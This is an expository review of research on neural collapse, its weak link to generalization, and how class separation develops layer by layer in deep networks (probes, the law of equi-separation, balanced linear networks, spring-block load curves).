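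Theorists have since tried to prove collapse for networks that compute their representations from the input. Xu and colleagues proved it for the squared loss, but they assumed that the weights are normalised in a particular way and that training reaches a solution that nearly fits the data. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, studied a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first layer in the rich regime. They proved that the spread within classes is small wherever both the training loss and the gradient are small, and that gradient flow with a little added noise reaches such points. Their theorem covers only the spread within classes, not the angles between the class means.

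*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) extended the theory to architectures in current use. The networks have many blocks, each adding a correction to the representation, and a normalisation step keeps the representations at a fixed length. The analysis assumes that all classes have the same number of examples and that identical inputs have the same label. As the number of blocks L grows, the solutions with the lowest penalised loss get closer to full collapse, at a distance of roughly 1/√L.

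The proof relies on the penalty shrinking as the work is spread over more blocks. Suppose the network has to multiply a number by 10, each block multiplies it by 1 + x, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights x². With one block, x must be 9 and the penalty is 81. With ten blocks the total penalty is 0.67, and with a hundred it is 0.05. In a very deep network, the layers below the last can therefore move the representations wherever the loss requires with almost no penalty, as the unconstrained model assumes.

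This works if each block has one layer of weights. If a block has two, so that it multiplies by 1 + x² and adds 2x² to the total penalty, the total levels off at about 4.6 as blocks are added. For such networks, the theorem requires the penalty on these layers to weaken as depth increases. Súkeník and colleagues say that with a constant penalty, the best solutions for some data sets do not approach collapse.

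They also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews. They left out the runs that had not converged, and among the rest, the deeper networks collapsed more. These experiments are needed because the theorem describes the best solutions, not the ones that gradient descent finds. The theorem also doesn't cover the pretraining of language models, because the same text can continue in different ways. They don't expect neural collapse in that case.

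The construction in the proof also shows that the result has little to do with generalization. Each training example gets its own group of blocks, which moves that example to the right place without moving the others, so the network could fit random labels just as well as true ones.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

Papyan and colleagues wrote that the geometry improves generalization and robustness. Their evidence was that test accuracy usually improved during the terminal phase, from the point where training error reached zero to the last epoch. It rose in 18 of the 21 cases, and the median change over all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. One network on STL-10, a small set of photographs, improved from 67.79% to 70.81%. But accuracy fell in the other three cases, including a drop from 65.04% to 62.38% for one ImageNet network. The networks also became harder to fool with small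 changes to the image. Other things, including the margin, also change late in training, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that the collapse caused the improvements.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argued that researchers had confused neural collapse on training data with neural collapse on new data. The paper considered only the gathering of each class at a point and defined three versions of it, all with a fixed training set and training that continues without limit.

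| Version | Where the representations end up |
|---|---|
| Train collapse | Every training example reaches the point for its class |
| Weak test collapse | Every new input reaches one of the K points, possibly the wrong one |
| Strong test collapse | Every new input reaches the point for its most probable class |

Both test versions have to hold for training sets of every size. Hui and colleagues measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance from the class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. For weak test collapse, they used a clustering method to find the K points. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps. The ratio for the training images fell towards zero, while both test ratios levelled off well above zero. Test collapse also failed in every other combination of network and data they tried. Even train collapse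 was incomplete in some of them, such as a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

In another experiment, Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 and stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁶. With more data, the test images clustered more tightly but the training images clustered less tightly, so the networks that generalized better had less train collapse. The researchers acknowledge that this result depends on stopping at a finite time, because they would expect unlimited training to eliminate the training spread for every sample size.

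They argue that collapse is not necessary for good test performance because two networks can make the same decisions with different representations. In practice, a network trained on each example at most once, as many large models are, never fits its training set closely enough to collapse, yet it can match the test performance of one that does. Collapse is not sufficient either. A network could map its training images perfectly to K points and classify all other images at random. Weak test collapse wouldn't prevent this, because new images could land on the wrong points.

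Strong test collapse would guarantee good performance, but Hui and colleagues consider it impossible in practice. It would have to hold even for a network trained on only ten images, so the best possible classifier could be recovered from that network's representations.

The failure of strong test collapse is therefore less informative than it sounds, since its definition requires something no learning method could achieve. A more modest claim is that test representations cluster more tightly as the training set grows. Galanti and colleagues had already studied the spread of test representations, but Hui and colleagues reply that such a result is not collapse, because the number of examples must stay fixed. Their own experiment supports the modest claim, and they accept that tighter test clusters went with lower test error. They still defend excluding it, because any network with lower test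 error needs less scattered test representations, so the tighter clusters may reflect good performance without explaining it.

### When the labels change

Collapse removes the differences between examples of the same class, and a later task may need them. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to sort ten kinds of image into only two groups, animals and objects, with five kinds in each. If every image ends up at one of two points, a classifier that uses these representations can give only two different answers, so it can be right about at most two of the ten kinds, or 20% of the images.

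They tested a less extreme version on eight of the CIFAR-10 classes. They trained a network on 20,000 images labelled only as animals or objects, and saved copies at different times. They then trained each copy further on 10,000 other images with the eight original labels, such as frog and truck, and tested it on 2,000 more. The copies with more train collapse reached lower accuracy on the eight classes. The result was the same for a network that first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and then all ten digits apart.

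The more collapsed copies had also trained longer on the broad labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training. The explanation is still plausible. He and Su's clustering of cats and dogs suggests that some information about the narrower classes is present during training, but a collapsed layer no longer contains it. A later task with the same broad classes wouldn't need that information.

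### Later tests of the link

Wu and Mondelli prove that collapse and good generalization can occur together. If a flat boundary can separate each class from the others by a margin, a network trained in two stages ends up with little spread within classes, and its test error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. However, the proof derives the bound on test error from how easily the data can be separated, not from the collapse. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to label, notes that a network can also collapse but generalize poorly because the signal in the data is weak.

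*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) tests whether collapse improves test performance by changing the amount of collapse. The paper uses grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. Collapse and a flat loss both appeared at about the time test performance improved. But networks pushed towards collapse generalized no better than networks kept from collapsing, while keeping networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, collapse leads to flatness, which would explain why the two tend to appear together.

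Their case for flatness is harder to square with the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that sharpness did not correlate well with test error. Both findings could be right if a network needs a certain amount of flatness to generalize but gains nothing from having more. The evidence against collapse as a cause doesn't depend on settling this, because it comes from changing the collapse directly. Even so, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as a structure that can improve generalization. (Model collapse is a separate problem, in which generative models get worse by training on their own output.)

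Zhu and colleagues' comparison of three optimizers supports the same conclusion. All three produced collapse on the same training images, but the resulting networks differed noticeably in test accuracy. Infinitely many networks can give the training images the same collapsed representations yet differ in how they treat new images. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explaining generalization requires examining the layers their model leaves out.

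## How classes separate from layer to layer

Researchers were measuring the layers before the last one several years before anyone described neural collapse. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced one of the main tools, the linear probe. To probe a layer, a researcher freezes the trained network, records the layer's representation of every image, and trains a separate linear classifier to predict the class from that representation alone. The probe's error on new images shows how well flat boundaries can separate the classes at that layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because probes can measure many places in the network without changing it.

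They probed ResNet-50, a residual network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, after each of its 16 blocks of layers.

| Where the probe reads | Probe error on new images |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| Block 1 | 94% |
| Block 4 | 87% |
| Block 8 | 77% |
| Block 12 | 57% |
| Block 16 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. This regularity was surprising, because the training loss depends only on the network's final scores, not on how well the earlier layers separate the classes. The layers can only rearrange the information about the class that is already in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier can use. Some of this rearrangement happens without training. In a small network for MNIST digits, layers with random weights lowered the probe error from 8% to 2%, so a trained network's probe error is easier to interpret next to the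 same network's error before training.

A probe is a trained model, so it can overfit. Early layers may produce millions of numbers, and a probe with that many inputs could fit random labels. Alain and Bengio therefore reduced the size of the representations before training probes on them, for example by averaging each channel over the whole image.

In *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Waagen, Rainey and colleagues measured class separation without an extra classifier. They connected the representations of images from two classes with the shortest possible tree of links, then counted the links between different classes. When both classes have the same number of images, the separation is 1 minus twice the share of these links. It is near 0 when the classes are mixed and near 1 when they are far apart. In the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, cats and dogs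 score 0.06, while ships and frogs score 0.75.

Waagen and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network five times and compared each layer with its untrained state. Training did not significantly change the average separation after the first convolution, but raised it by 0.13 to 0.21 after the fourth and by 0.61 to 0.72 at the final layer. When they trained on random labels instead, the four convolutional layers hardly changed, and almost all the separation appeared in the last two layers. Training accuracy doesn't show this difference, since a network can fit true and random labels equally well.

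### Separation fuzziness

These studies found that separation generally improves with depth, but they did not give a formula for how fast. He and Su looked for one with a measure from classical statistics. Suppose there are n training images in K classes, with n_k images in class k. At a given layer, let x_ki be the representation of image i in class k, x̄_k the mean of that class, and x̄ the mean of all the images. Two matrices describe the spread within classes and the spread between them:

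SSw = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

SSb = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ

Separation fuzziness is then

D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

where SSb⁺ is the pseudo-inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. For each independent direction in which the class means differ, D takes the variance within classes, divides it by the variance of the means, and adds up the results. Directions in which the means do not differ don't count. With equally large classes, D is K times the measure that Papyan and colleagues applied to the last layer.

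In one dimension the matrices are single numbers. For example, two classes with values {0, 2} and {4, 6} have means 1 and 5, and the overall mean is 3. Every value lies 1 from its class mean, so SSw is 1, and both class means lie 2 from the overall mean, so SSb is 4. D is therefore 1/4, or 0.25. If a layer halves the spread around each mean, the classes become {0.5, 1.5} and {4.5, 5.5}. SSw falls to 0.25, SSb stays at 4, and D falls to 0.0625.

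Multiplying every value by 3 would multiply both SSw and SSb by 9 and leave D alone. The same cancellation works in higher dimensions. A linear layer that multiplies each representation by an invertible matrix A turns SSw into A SSw Aᵀ and SSb into A SSb Aᵀ. If SSb has an ordinary inverse, the product becomes

A (SSw SSb⁻¹) A⁻¹

and its trace is the same as before. In practice SSb has no ordinary inverse, because the means of ten classes differ in at most nine directions and a layer may have 100. With the pseudo-inverse, the cancellation is still exact for rotations and uniform rescaling, but other linear maps can change D. He and Su describe it as roughly unchanged by linear transformations, and conclude that the nonlinear step is crucial.

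ReLU can lower D by removing differences within a class. If the classes are again {0, 2} and {4, 6}, and the first layer computes ReLU(4 − x), the classes become {4, 2} and {0, 0}, and D falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If the second layer then computes ReLU(2 − x), the classes become {0, 0} and {2, 2}, and D falls to zero.

### The law of equi-separation

He and Su measured D on the training images after every layer of a trained network and found that, approximately,

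D_l ≈ ρ^l × D₀

where D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw input, D_l is the fuzziness after l layers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the fuzziness by about the same factor, so a plot of log D against the layer number is close to a straight line. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness about every 3.5 layers. At exactly this rate, the fuzziness would fall as follows.

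| Layers passed | Share of the starting fuzziness left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 19 | 2% |

The layers are equal only in ratio. The first five remove 63% of the original fuzziness, and the last four about 3%.

In their main experiments, He and Su used 1,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, and shrank each to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained fully connected ReLU networks, usually with 100 neurons per layer, for 600 epochs. They tried three depths (4, 8 and 20 layers) and three optimisers (stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum, and Adam). In all nine combinations, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

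They found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, larger images, training sets of up to 5,000 images, and training sets in which five classes had five times as many examples as the others. Larger or less balanced training sets could slow the decay. The pattern also held for each class separately, but with more noise.

The pattern develops during training. Before training, the fuzziness may rise from layer to layer. The layers near the input improve fastest at first, and the later ones then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the correlation had reached −0.996 by epoch 100, but the fuzziness of the last layer kept falling until after epoch 400. He and Su conclude that the law appears before neural collapse, so it isn't just a by-product of a finished collapse.

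A correlation near −1 is weaker evidence of equal shares than it looks, because any fairly steady decline produces one. If each of the first ten layers in a 20-layer network lowered log D by twice as much as each of the next nine, the correlation would still be −0.987. The values that He and Su report for their 20-layer networks are closer to −1, so the layers must have been more even than in this example. For the 4-layer networks, the line is fitted to only four points. The factors D_{l+1}/D_l would be a better test, since under the law they should all be about equal.

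### Choosing depth and width

He and Su suggest using the law to design networks. For a given ρ, the fuzziness at the last hidden layer of an L-layer network is ρ^(L−1) times the starting value, so a network with two or three layers is unlikely to separate the classes well. But ρ tends to rise as layers are added, and very deep networks are harder to train. The 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. To match the final fuzziness of a 20-layer network with a ρ of 0.818, an 8-layer network needs a ρ of about 0.58.

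The depth with the lowest final fuzziness was 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. He and Su point out that this is also the order of the datasets' difficulty. These depths are optimal for separating the training images, but not necessarily for test accuracy. The law has no formula for how ρ depends on depth, so a designer would have to train networks of several depths and measure their final fuzziness, and could just as easily compare their errors on held-out images.

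He and Su tested the effect of width in 8-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST. Layers of 20 neurons were too narrow to separate the classes well, but once layers were wide enough, adding neurons helped little. Wide layers followed by narrow ones did better than the reverse. He and Su therefore recommend using about the same width throughout, or wider layers near the input.

### Small changes to the weights

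He and Su also prove that equal shares make a network's separation less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Write r_l for the factor by which layer l multiplies the fuzziness. The whole network then multiplies it by

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_{L−1}

Suppose that a disturbance adds the same small amount ε to every factor. To a first approximation, R changes by

R × ε × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_{L−1})

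For a given R, the sum in brackets is smallest when all the factors are equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. With two layers and R = 0.25, for example, a disturbance of 0.01 has these effects:

| Factors | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2601 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.2626 |

The result depends on adding the same ε to every factor. If the disturbance raised every factor by 1%, both networks would end at 0.2550, and equal shares would have no advantage. If some layers were more exposed than others, the best arrangement would have those layers do less of the separation. He and Su acknowledge that a constant disturbance is improbable in practice. Testing whether the assumption is realistic would require perturbing the weights of trained networks and measuring how much each factor changes. The proposition also concerns the separation of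 the training images, so it doesn't guarantee that the test accuracy is robust.

### Equal shares and test accuracy

The evidence on test accuracy comes from two 20-layer networks that He and Su trained on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and the other with half of its layers frozen at a time. The ordinary network scored about four points higher on new images and followed the law more closely, with a correlation of −0.997 against −0.971.

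This is weak evidence that the law improves accuracy, because freezing changes more than how evenly fuzziness declines across the layers. The lower half first adapted to an upper half with random weights, then could not adjust while the upper half learned. That alone could have produced both worse representations and an uneven decline in fuzziness, without one causing the other. Both networks are also poor classifiers, so the result may not carry over to networks people would use.

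He and Su report that some networks with good test performance do not follow the law. The law is therefore not necessary for good performance. They add that further training could restore it in such networks, with test performance about the same or better. A stronger test would change how evenly the layers contribute to separating the classes while keeping the rest of the training the same.

Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that separating the training classes too much can lead to overfitting, because features that work on new data require the classes to stay somewhat entangled. Measuring D on the training images can't show whether separation is useful or reflects memorization. On test images, He and Su found what they call a fuzzy version of the law in 4-, 8- and 20-layer networks.

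### Where the pattern weakens

The first concern is how He and Su chose the learning rates. For stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, they trained at seven rates from 0.001 to 1 and kept the network that best fitted the law at the last epoch. They did the same with five rates for Adam. The correlations near −1 are therefore the best of several attempts, and they show that networks can follow the law closely, not how closely a typical network does. A separate comparison of 9-layer networks found the pattern at rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, so it does not depend on one particular rate. But the published correlations don't show how often a practitioner who chose the rate for accuracy would see the pattern.

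The law also depends on batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread within every training batch. Without it, the networks were hard to train, and even the well-trained ones often showed no clear pattern. He and Su suggest that batch normalization makes the layers more alike. If so, the equal shares may result partly from this design choice and not only from depth and gradient descent.

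Convolutional networks follow the law less exactly. He and Su found that AlexNet and VGG, two image networks, followed it after they enlarged the filters and added input channels. In a simplified version of VGG, the law held with 64 channels per layer on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. They write that the law requires a delicate balance of depth, filter size, pooling and image size.

In residual networks, the law does not hold from layer to layer, but He and Su recovered it by measuring after each block. They take this as a way to find a network's basic working units. Blocks of three layers seemed to lower the fuzziness more than blocks of two, so we should expect only blocks of the same design to lower it by equal shares. Even when measured by block, the pattern is less clear in ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They did not find it in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to tell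 positive film reviews from negative ones.

They argue that if every layer makes a small and equal contribution, a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, so interpretability researchers should consider all the layers together. The measurement doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because D is an average over every training image and class. Two layers can lower D equally even when one of them matters far more for a particular image.

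### Other networks and other measures

He and Su thank three people for reproducing their experiments, so the original results do not depend on one person's work. It is less certain whether the pattern holds under other conditions.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an independent test, because its measure is D divided by the number of classes. The researchers applied it to a 6-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, each trained on five image datasets. In most cases the measure fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off. They conclude that almost all of the reduction happens in the shallower layers.

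A plateau contradicts the law, which requires each later layer to keep lowering the fuzziness by the same factor. An early concentration of the reduction would not contradict it alone, since lowering the fuzziness by the same factor at each layer also puts most of the reduction early. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training didn't significantly lower the measure in any clear pattern.

The two studies trained their networks differently. Parker and colleagues used the squared loss, far more images (up to 5,000 per class), layers of 4,096 neurons in the fully connected network, and a weight-decay penalty 50 times weaker. They also did not choose learning rates to fit the law. Any of these differences could explain the plateau, and finding out which would take further experiments.

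The later layers still helped separate the classes, because the angles between the class means kept widening through the full depth of most networks. Parker and colleagues also checked at each layer how often the class with the nearest mean differed from the network's final prediction. This rate fell to zero before the last layers on simple data such as MNIST, but only at the end on CIFAR-100.

Other studies find a geometric decline with a simpler measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, divide the total variance within classes by the total variance between class means:

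C = Tr(SSw) / Tr(SSb)

In fully connected ReLU networks with 8 and 16 layers, C fell by roughly the same factor at each layer. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports a similar decline for a related measure in both linear and ReLU networks.

But C and D can behave very differently. Suppose two class means lie at −1 and 1 along one axis, and the variance within classes is 0.25 along this axis and 0.75 along a second one. Then D is 0.25 and C is 1. A linear layer that shrinks the second axis to a tenth leaves D at 0.25 but lowers C to about 0.26, because C also includes variation in directions that don't distinguish the classes.

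Wang and colleagues found this kind of compression in a network with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. C kept falling through the linear layers, much as it did in a fully nonlinear network. The geometric decline of C supports the general idea of steady progress through the layers, but it does not replicate the law for D, and the two may have different causes. The studies also disagree about depth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on real images, C fell at about the same rate regardless of the number of layers, so deeper networks compressed their classes more. He and Su found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers left the classes less well separated.

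Probes and variance ratios can lead to different conclusions about the same network. A probe tests whether a linear boundary separates the classes, while C and D measure how tightly each class is packed compared with the distances between the class means. In the 8-layer networks that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, linear probes fitted to the early layers already labelled nearly all the training images correctly, yet C continued to fall in the later layers.

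*On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) found the opposite problem in networks that add and remove connections during training. It measured the variance between classes and the variance within them separately. In some networks both had shrunk, so their ratio stayed favourable, but probes of the same layers were no more accurate. Reporting both variances alongside the ratio would reveal such cases.

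Linear probes do not always show the usual pattern. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) confirmed that separability in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, rises with depth and over training. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, separability rose at all the probed layers early in training but, unlike in ResNet-50, did not keep rising steadily. The paper suggests that transformers, which have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, may build their representations differently.

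*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one of the earlier studies that He and Su cite, tracked class clustering through the layers of networks of different depths, and of networks trained with partly wrong labels. It found that clustering seemed to improve in deeper networks, but did not propose a constant rate. According to *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), a constant rate is only one possibility. In its account, the balance between nonlinearity and noise in training determines whether the shallow layers separate the classes most, the deep layers do, or all layers contribute equally.

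## Why layers share the work equally or unequally

A network can have the same training loss whether its layers share the work equally or unequally. For example, it could multiply a number by 16 in four layers using the factors 2, 2, 2 and 2 or the factors 16, 1, 1 and 1. If training tends to produce one of these splits, the cause must be the training rule, the starting weights or the noise in training. Deep linear networks are the best place to start, because theorists can calculate exactly how gradient flow changes them.

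### Balance in deep linear networks

Suppose each of the four layers has a single weight, so that the network multiplies its input by p = w₁w₂w₃w₄. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_l is L′(p) × p/w_l, where L′(p) is the derivative with respect to the product. Under gradient flow each weight moves at minus this rate, so

d(w_l²)/dt = 2w_l × dw_l/dt = −2pL′(p)

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so the four squared weights change at the same rate and the differences between them stay constant. This is the simplest case of the conserved difference between neighbouring layers that Simon and colleagues review.

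If the weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this balanced case to one equation for the common weight z. For four layers and a target gain of 16, it is

dz/dt = z³(16 − z⁴)

Growth stops at z = 2, so each layer contributes a factor of 2.

Weights that start at different sizes still differ after training. If the first weight starts at 2 and the other three at 1, the square of the first stays 3 larger than the square of each of the others throughout training, and the network reaches a gain of 16 with weights of about 2.53, 1.85, 1.85 and 1.85. The first weight began twice as large as the others and ended only 1.37 times as large, because a fixed difference between the squares matters less as the weights grow.

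When the layers are matrices, balance means that W_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}. Neighbouring layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer stretched. In a four-layer network, a direction with total gain 16 gets a factor of 2 from each layer, and one with total gain 81 gets a factor of 3.

The conservation rule holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) explains that the proofs for gradient flow do not simply carry over to ordinary gradient descent. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use an earlier result that weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance between neighbouring linear layers as exp(−2λt), so an unbalanced start makes no difference in the end.

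Nonlinearity weakens the rule. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow still balances the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron, and preserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. But the full matrix rule holds only for neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them, so two neighbouring ReLU layers can have equal total squared weights and still stretch different directions.

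### From equal gains to equal separation

A layer separates classes by stretching the differences between them more than the differences within them. A layer that doubles every representation has a gain of 2 but leaves the classes no better separated, because it stretches both equally. Wang and colleagues prove that a balanced linear network can separate classes evenly across its layers, as measured by C, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class means.

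In a four-layer network trained on 256 images per class, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, each class mean has length 1/16. The network has to turn this mean into a label of length 1, so it needs a gain of 16 along the class means, or 2 per layer. In the remaining directions, which contain all the variation within classes, the layers before the last keep a small gain left over from their starting weights. If this gain is 0.5, each of these layers multiplies the variance between classes by 4 and the variance within them by 0.25, which divides C by 16. In the general theorem, each layer multiplies C by about ε²/n^(1/L), where ε is the leftover gain, n the number of images per class and L the number of layers.

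The theorem needs strong assumptions. The classes must be equally large and the images nearly at right angles to each other. The weights must be the smallest that fit the labels, nearly balanced, and about equally weak in all the remaining directions. Wang and colleagues can justify the conditions on the weights when the data are exactly orthogonal and gradient flow starts from scaled rotation matrices. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which linear networks trained on real images from ordinary starting weights still compressed the classes at a roughly even rate.

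He and Su's main experiment does not meet these conditions. It used 1,000 images of only 100 pixels each, and at most 100 vectors can all be at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions. Wang and colleagues reply that the early layers of a nonlinear network make the classes linearly separable, and that the later layers then behave much like linear ones.

The linear theory also uses a different measure, C, from He and Su's separation fuzziness, D, and no relaxation of the theory's assumptions would remove that difference. D counts variation within classes only along directions in which the class means differ. The example with right angles has no such variation, so D is zero at every layer, including the input. The linear theory proves that gradient flow can produce equal shares of C, but it does not explain the law of equi-separation as He and Su measured it.

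### Load curves

In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić begin with the many networks that do not share the work equally. They plot log C after each layer and call the result the load curve. The contribution of layer l is the drop it causes,

d_l = log C_{l−1} − log C_l

A straight load curve means all the layers contribute equally. If the curve is concave, falling slowly at first and steeply at the end, the deep layers contribute the most. If it is convex, falling steeply and then flattening, the shallow layers contribute the most.

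Shi and colleagues trained networks with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on 2,560 MNIST digits, varying the nonlinearity and the noise separately. They controlled the nonlinearity with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives ordinary ReLU. They varied the noise by corrupting the images and labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches, or increasing dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

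They arranged the load curves in a grid of noise against nonlinearity, called a phase diagram after the charts physicists use to show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The curves were concave when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, then became straight and finally convex as the noise increased. This pattern appeared with all four kinds of noise, in networks of different widths and depths, and in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing batch normalization with a fixed scaling factor kept the general pattern but made the curves more irregular.

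Noise also bent the curve in a linear network trained on orthogonal data. With a learning rate of 0.001, the curve was straight, as the balance theory predicts. Raising the rate to 0.01 or adding 10% dropout made the shallow layers do a larger share of the work. So even when the theorem's assumptions about data and starting weights hold, the layers share the work equally only if training adds little noise.

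The choice of C over D matters most for these linear networks, where D did not capture the differences between layers. In ReLU networks, the two measures gave comparable load curves. The linear row of the phase diagram therefore has no counterpart in He and Su's measure. For ReLU networks, the diagram may explain why He and Su found the clearest pattern after choosing among several learning rates. Changing the learning rate also changes the noise, so they may have been selecting the noise level at which the load curve is straight.

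### Springs, friction and shaking

Shi and colleagues explain the phase diagram by comparing a network to a row of blocks joined by springs. The left end of the chain is attached to a wall, which stands for the training data, and the right end to a fixed target, which stands for the labels. Each spring is a layer, and its extension is the layer's contribution to separating the classes. Friction under the blocks stands for nonlinearity, and random pushes stand for training noise. An untrained network does not separate the data, so all the blocks start at the wall and the last spring carries the entire load.

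Block l feels a pull to the right from spring l+1 and a pull to the left from spring l. If all the springs have stiffness k, the net pull is k(d_{l+1} − d_l). Without friction, the block moves until this is zero, so all the springs end up equally long. With friction μ, the block stops as soon as the net pull has fallen to μ, which leaves

d_{l+1} − d_l = μ/k

Each spring is then longer than the one before it by the same amount. For example, a chain of three blocks and four springs might have a total length of 1, a stiffness of 1 and friction of 0.1. If the first spring has length a, the others have lengths a + 0.1, a + 0.2 and a + 0.3. The total is 4a + 0.6 = 1, so a is 0.1 and the lengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the friction were above 1/6, the first block would never move, and the first layer of the corresponding network would learn nothing.

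Noise can change this because it pushes blocks in both directions. Let friction be μ_R when a block moves right and μ_L when it moves left. Without noise, the blocks only ever move right, so μ_L has no effect. Under strong noise, a block moves right and left about equally often, and the two kinds of friction partly cancel. The average is (μ_R − μ_L)/2, and the difference between neighbouring springs becomes

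d_{l+1} − d_l ≈ (μ_R − μ_L)/(2k)

If μ_L is larger than μ_R, the difference is negative and the order reverses. The table continues the example with μ_R = 0.1 and μ_L = 0.3.

| Conditions | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 | Load curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, no noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Straight |
| Friction, no noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Concave |
| Friction, strong noise | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Convex |

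At some intermediate level of noise, the springs all extend equally, so the chain reproduces the whole sequence seen in the networks. If μ_L equalled μ_R, strong noise would even out the extensions but not reverse their order.

The reversal therefore depends on friction being stronger to the left. Noise such as dropout accumulates as data passes through the network, so the deepest layers have the noisiest gradients. Shi and colleagues argue that leftward friction has a similar effect, because it matters only when there is noise. They argue this informally and do not derive the stronger leftward friction from a network's equations.

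The idea came from a folding ruler. When the researchers pinned one end and pulled the other slowly, the outer segments opened and the inner ones hardly moved. When they pulled with quick jerks, all the segments opened about equally. They describe the resemblance to a network as anecdotal.

### Straight load curves and test accuracy

The evenly stretched chain stores the least elastic energy. In the example, it stores 0.125 units, compared with 0.15 when friction makes the springs stretch unequally. This stability led Shi and colleagues to check whether networks with straight load curves also do better on new data.

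In their phase diagrams, the networks with the straightest load curves had the highest test accuracy. In one series of single runs on MNIST, a learning rate of 0.0001 gave a concave curve and 91.93% accuracy, 0.001 gave a nearly straight one and 92.52%, and 0.01 gave a convex one and 89.99%. When they trained on all of Fashion-MNIST, the most accurate networks again had the straightest curves. They also found the pattern in tasks where the network predicts a number, after replacing C with the error of the best linear prediction from each layer, much like a linear probe. On CIFAR-10, however, when they varied the learning rate, the most accurate networks had slightly concave curves.

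They then tried to use the load curve to improve a network. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on MNIST for about 4,000 epochs, until it converged with a concave curve. According to the theory, more noise should straighten the curve, so they added 5% dropout and continued training. The curve straightened and test accuracy rose. When they raised dropout to 30% at epoch 8,000, the curve became convex and accuracy fell.

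This is a successful prediction about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that the shape affects accuracy. Engineers already use dropout to reduce overfitting, and too much of it usually hurts, so a little could have helped this network and a lot could have harmed it for reasons unrelated to how the layers share the work. The phase diagrams have the same problem, since every change in noise or nonlinearity could affect accuracy directly. Still, four quite different sources of noise gave their best results at about the same shape of curve.

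The load curve can also show which layers contribute nothing. In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving, and even got worse, between layers 14 and 18. Shi and colleagues removed the layers after the thirteenth and trained a new output layer. The shortened network classified 89.6% of test images correctly, and retraining the whole network raised its accuracy to 90.1%.

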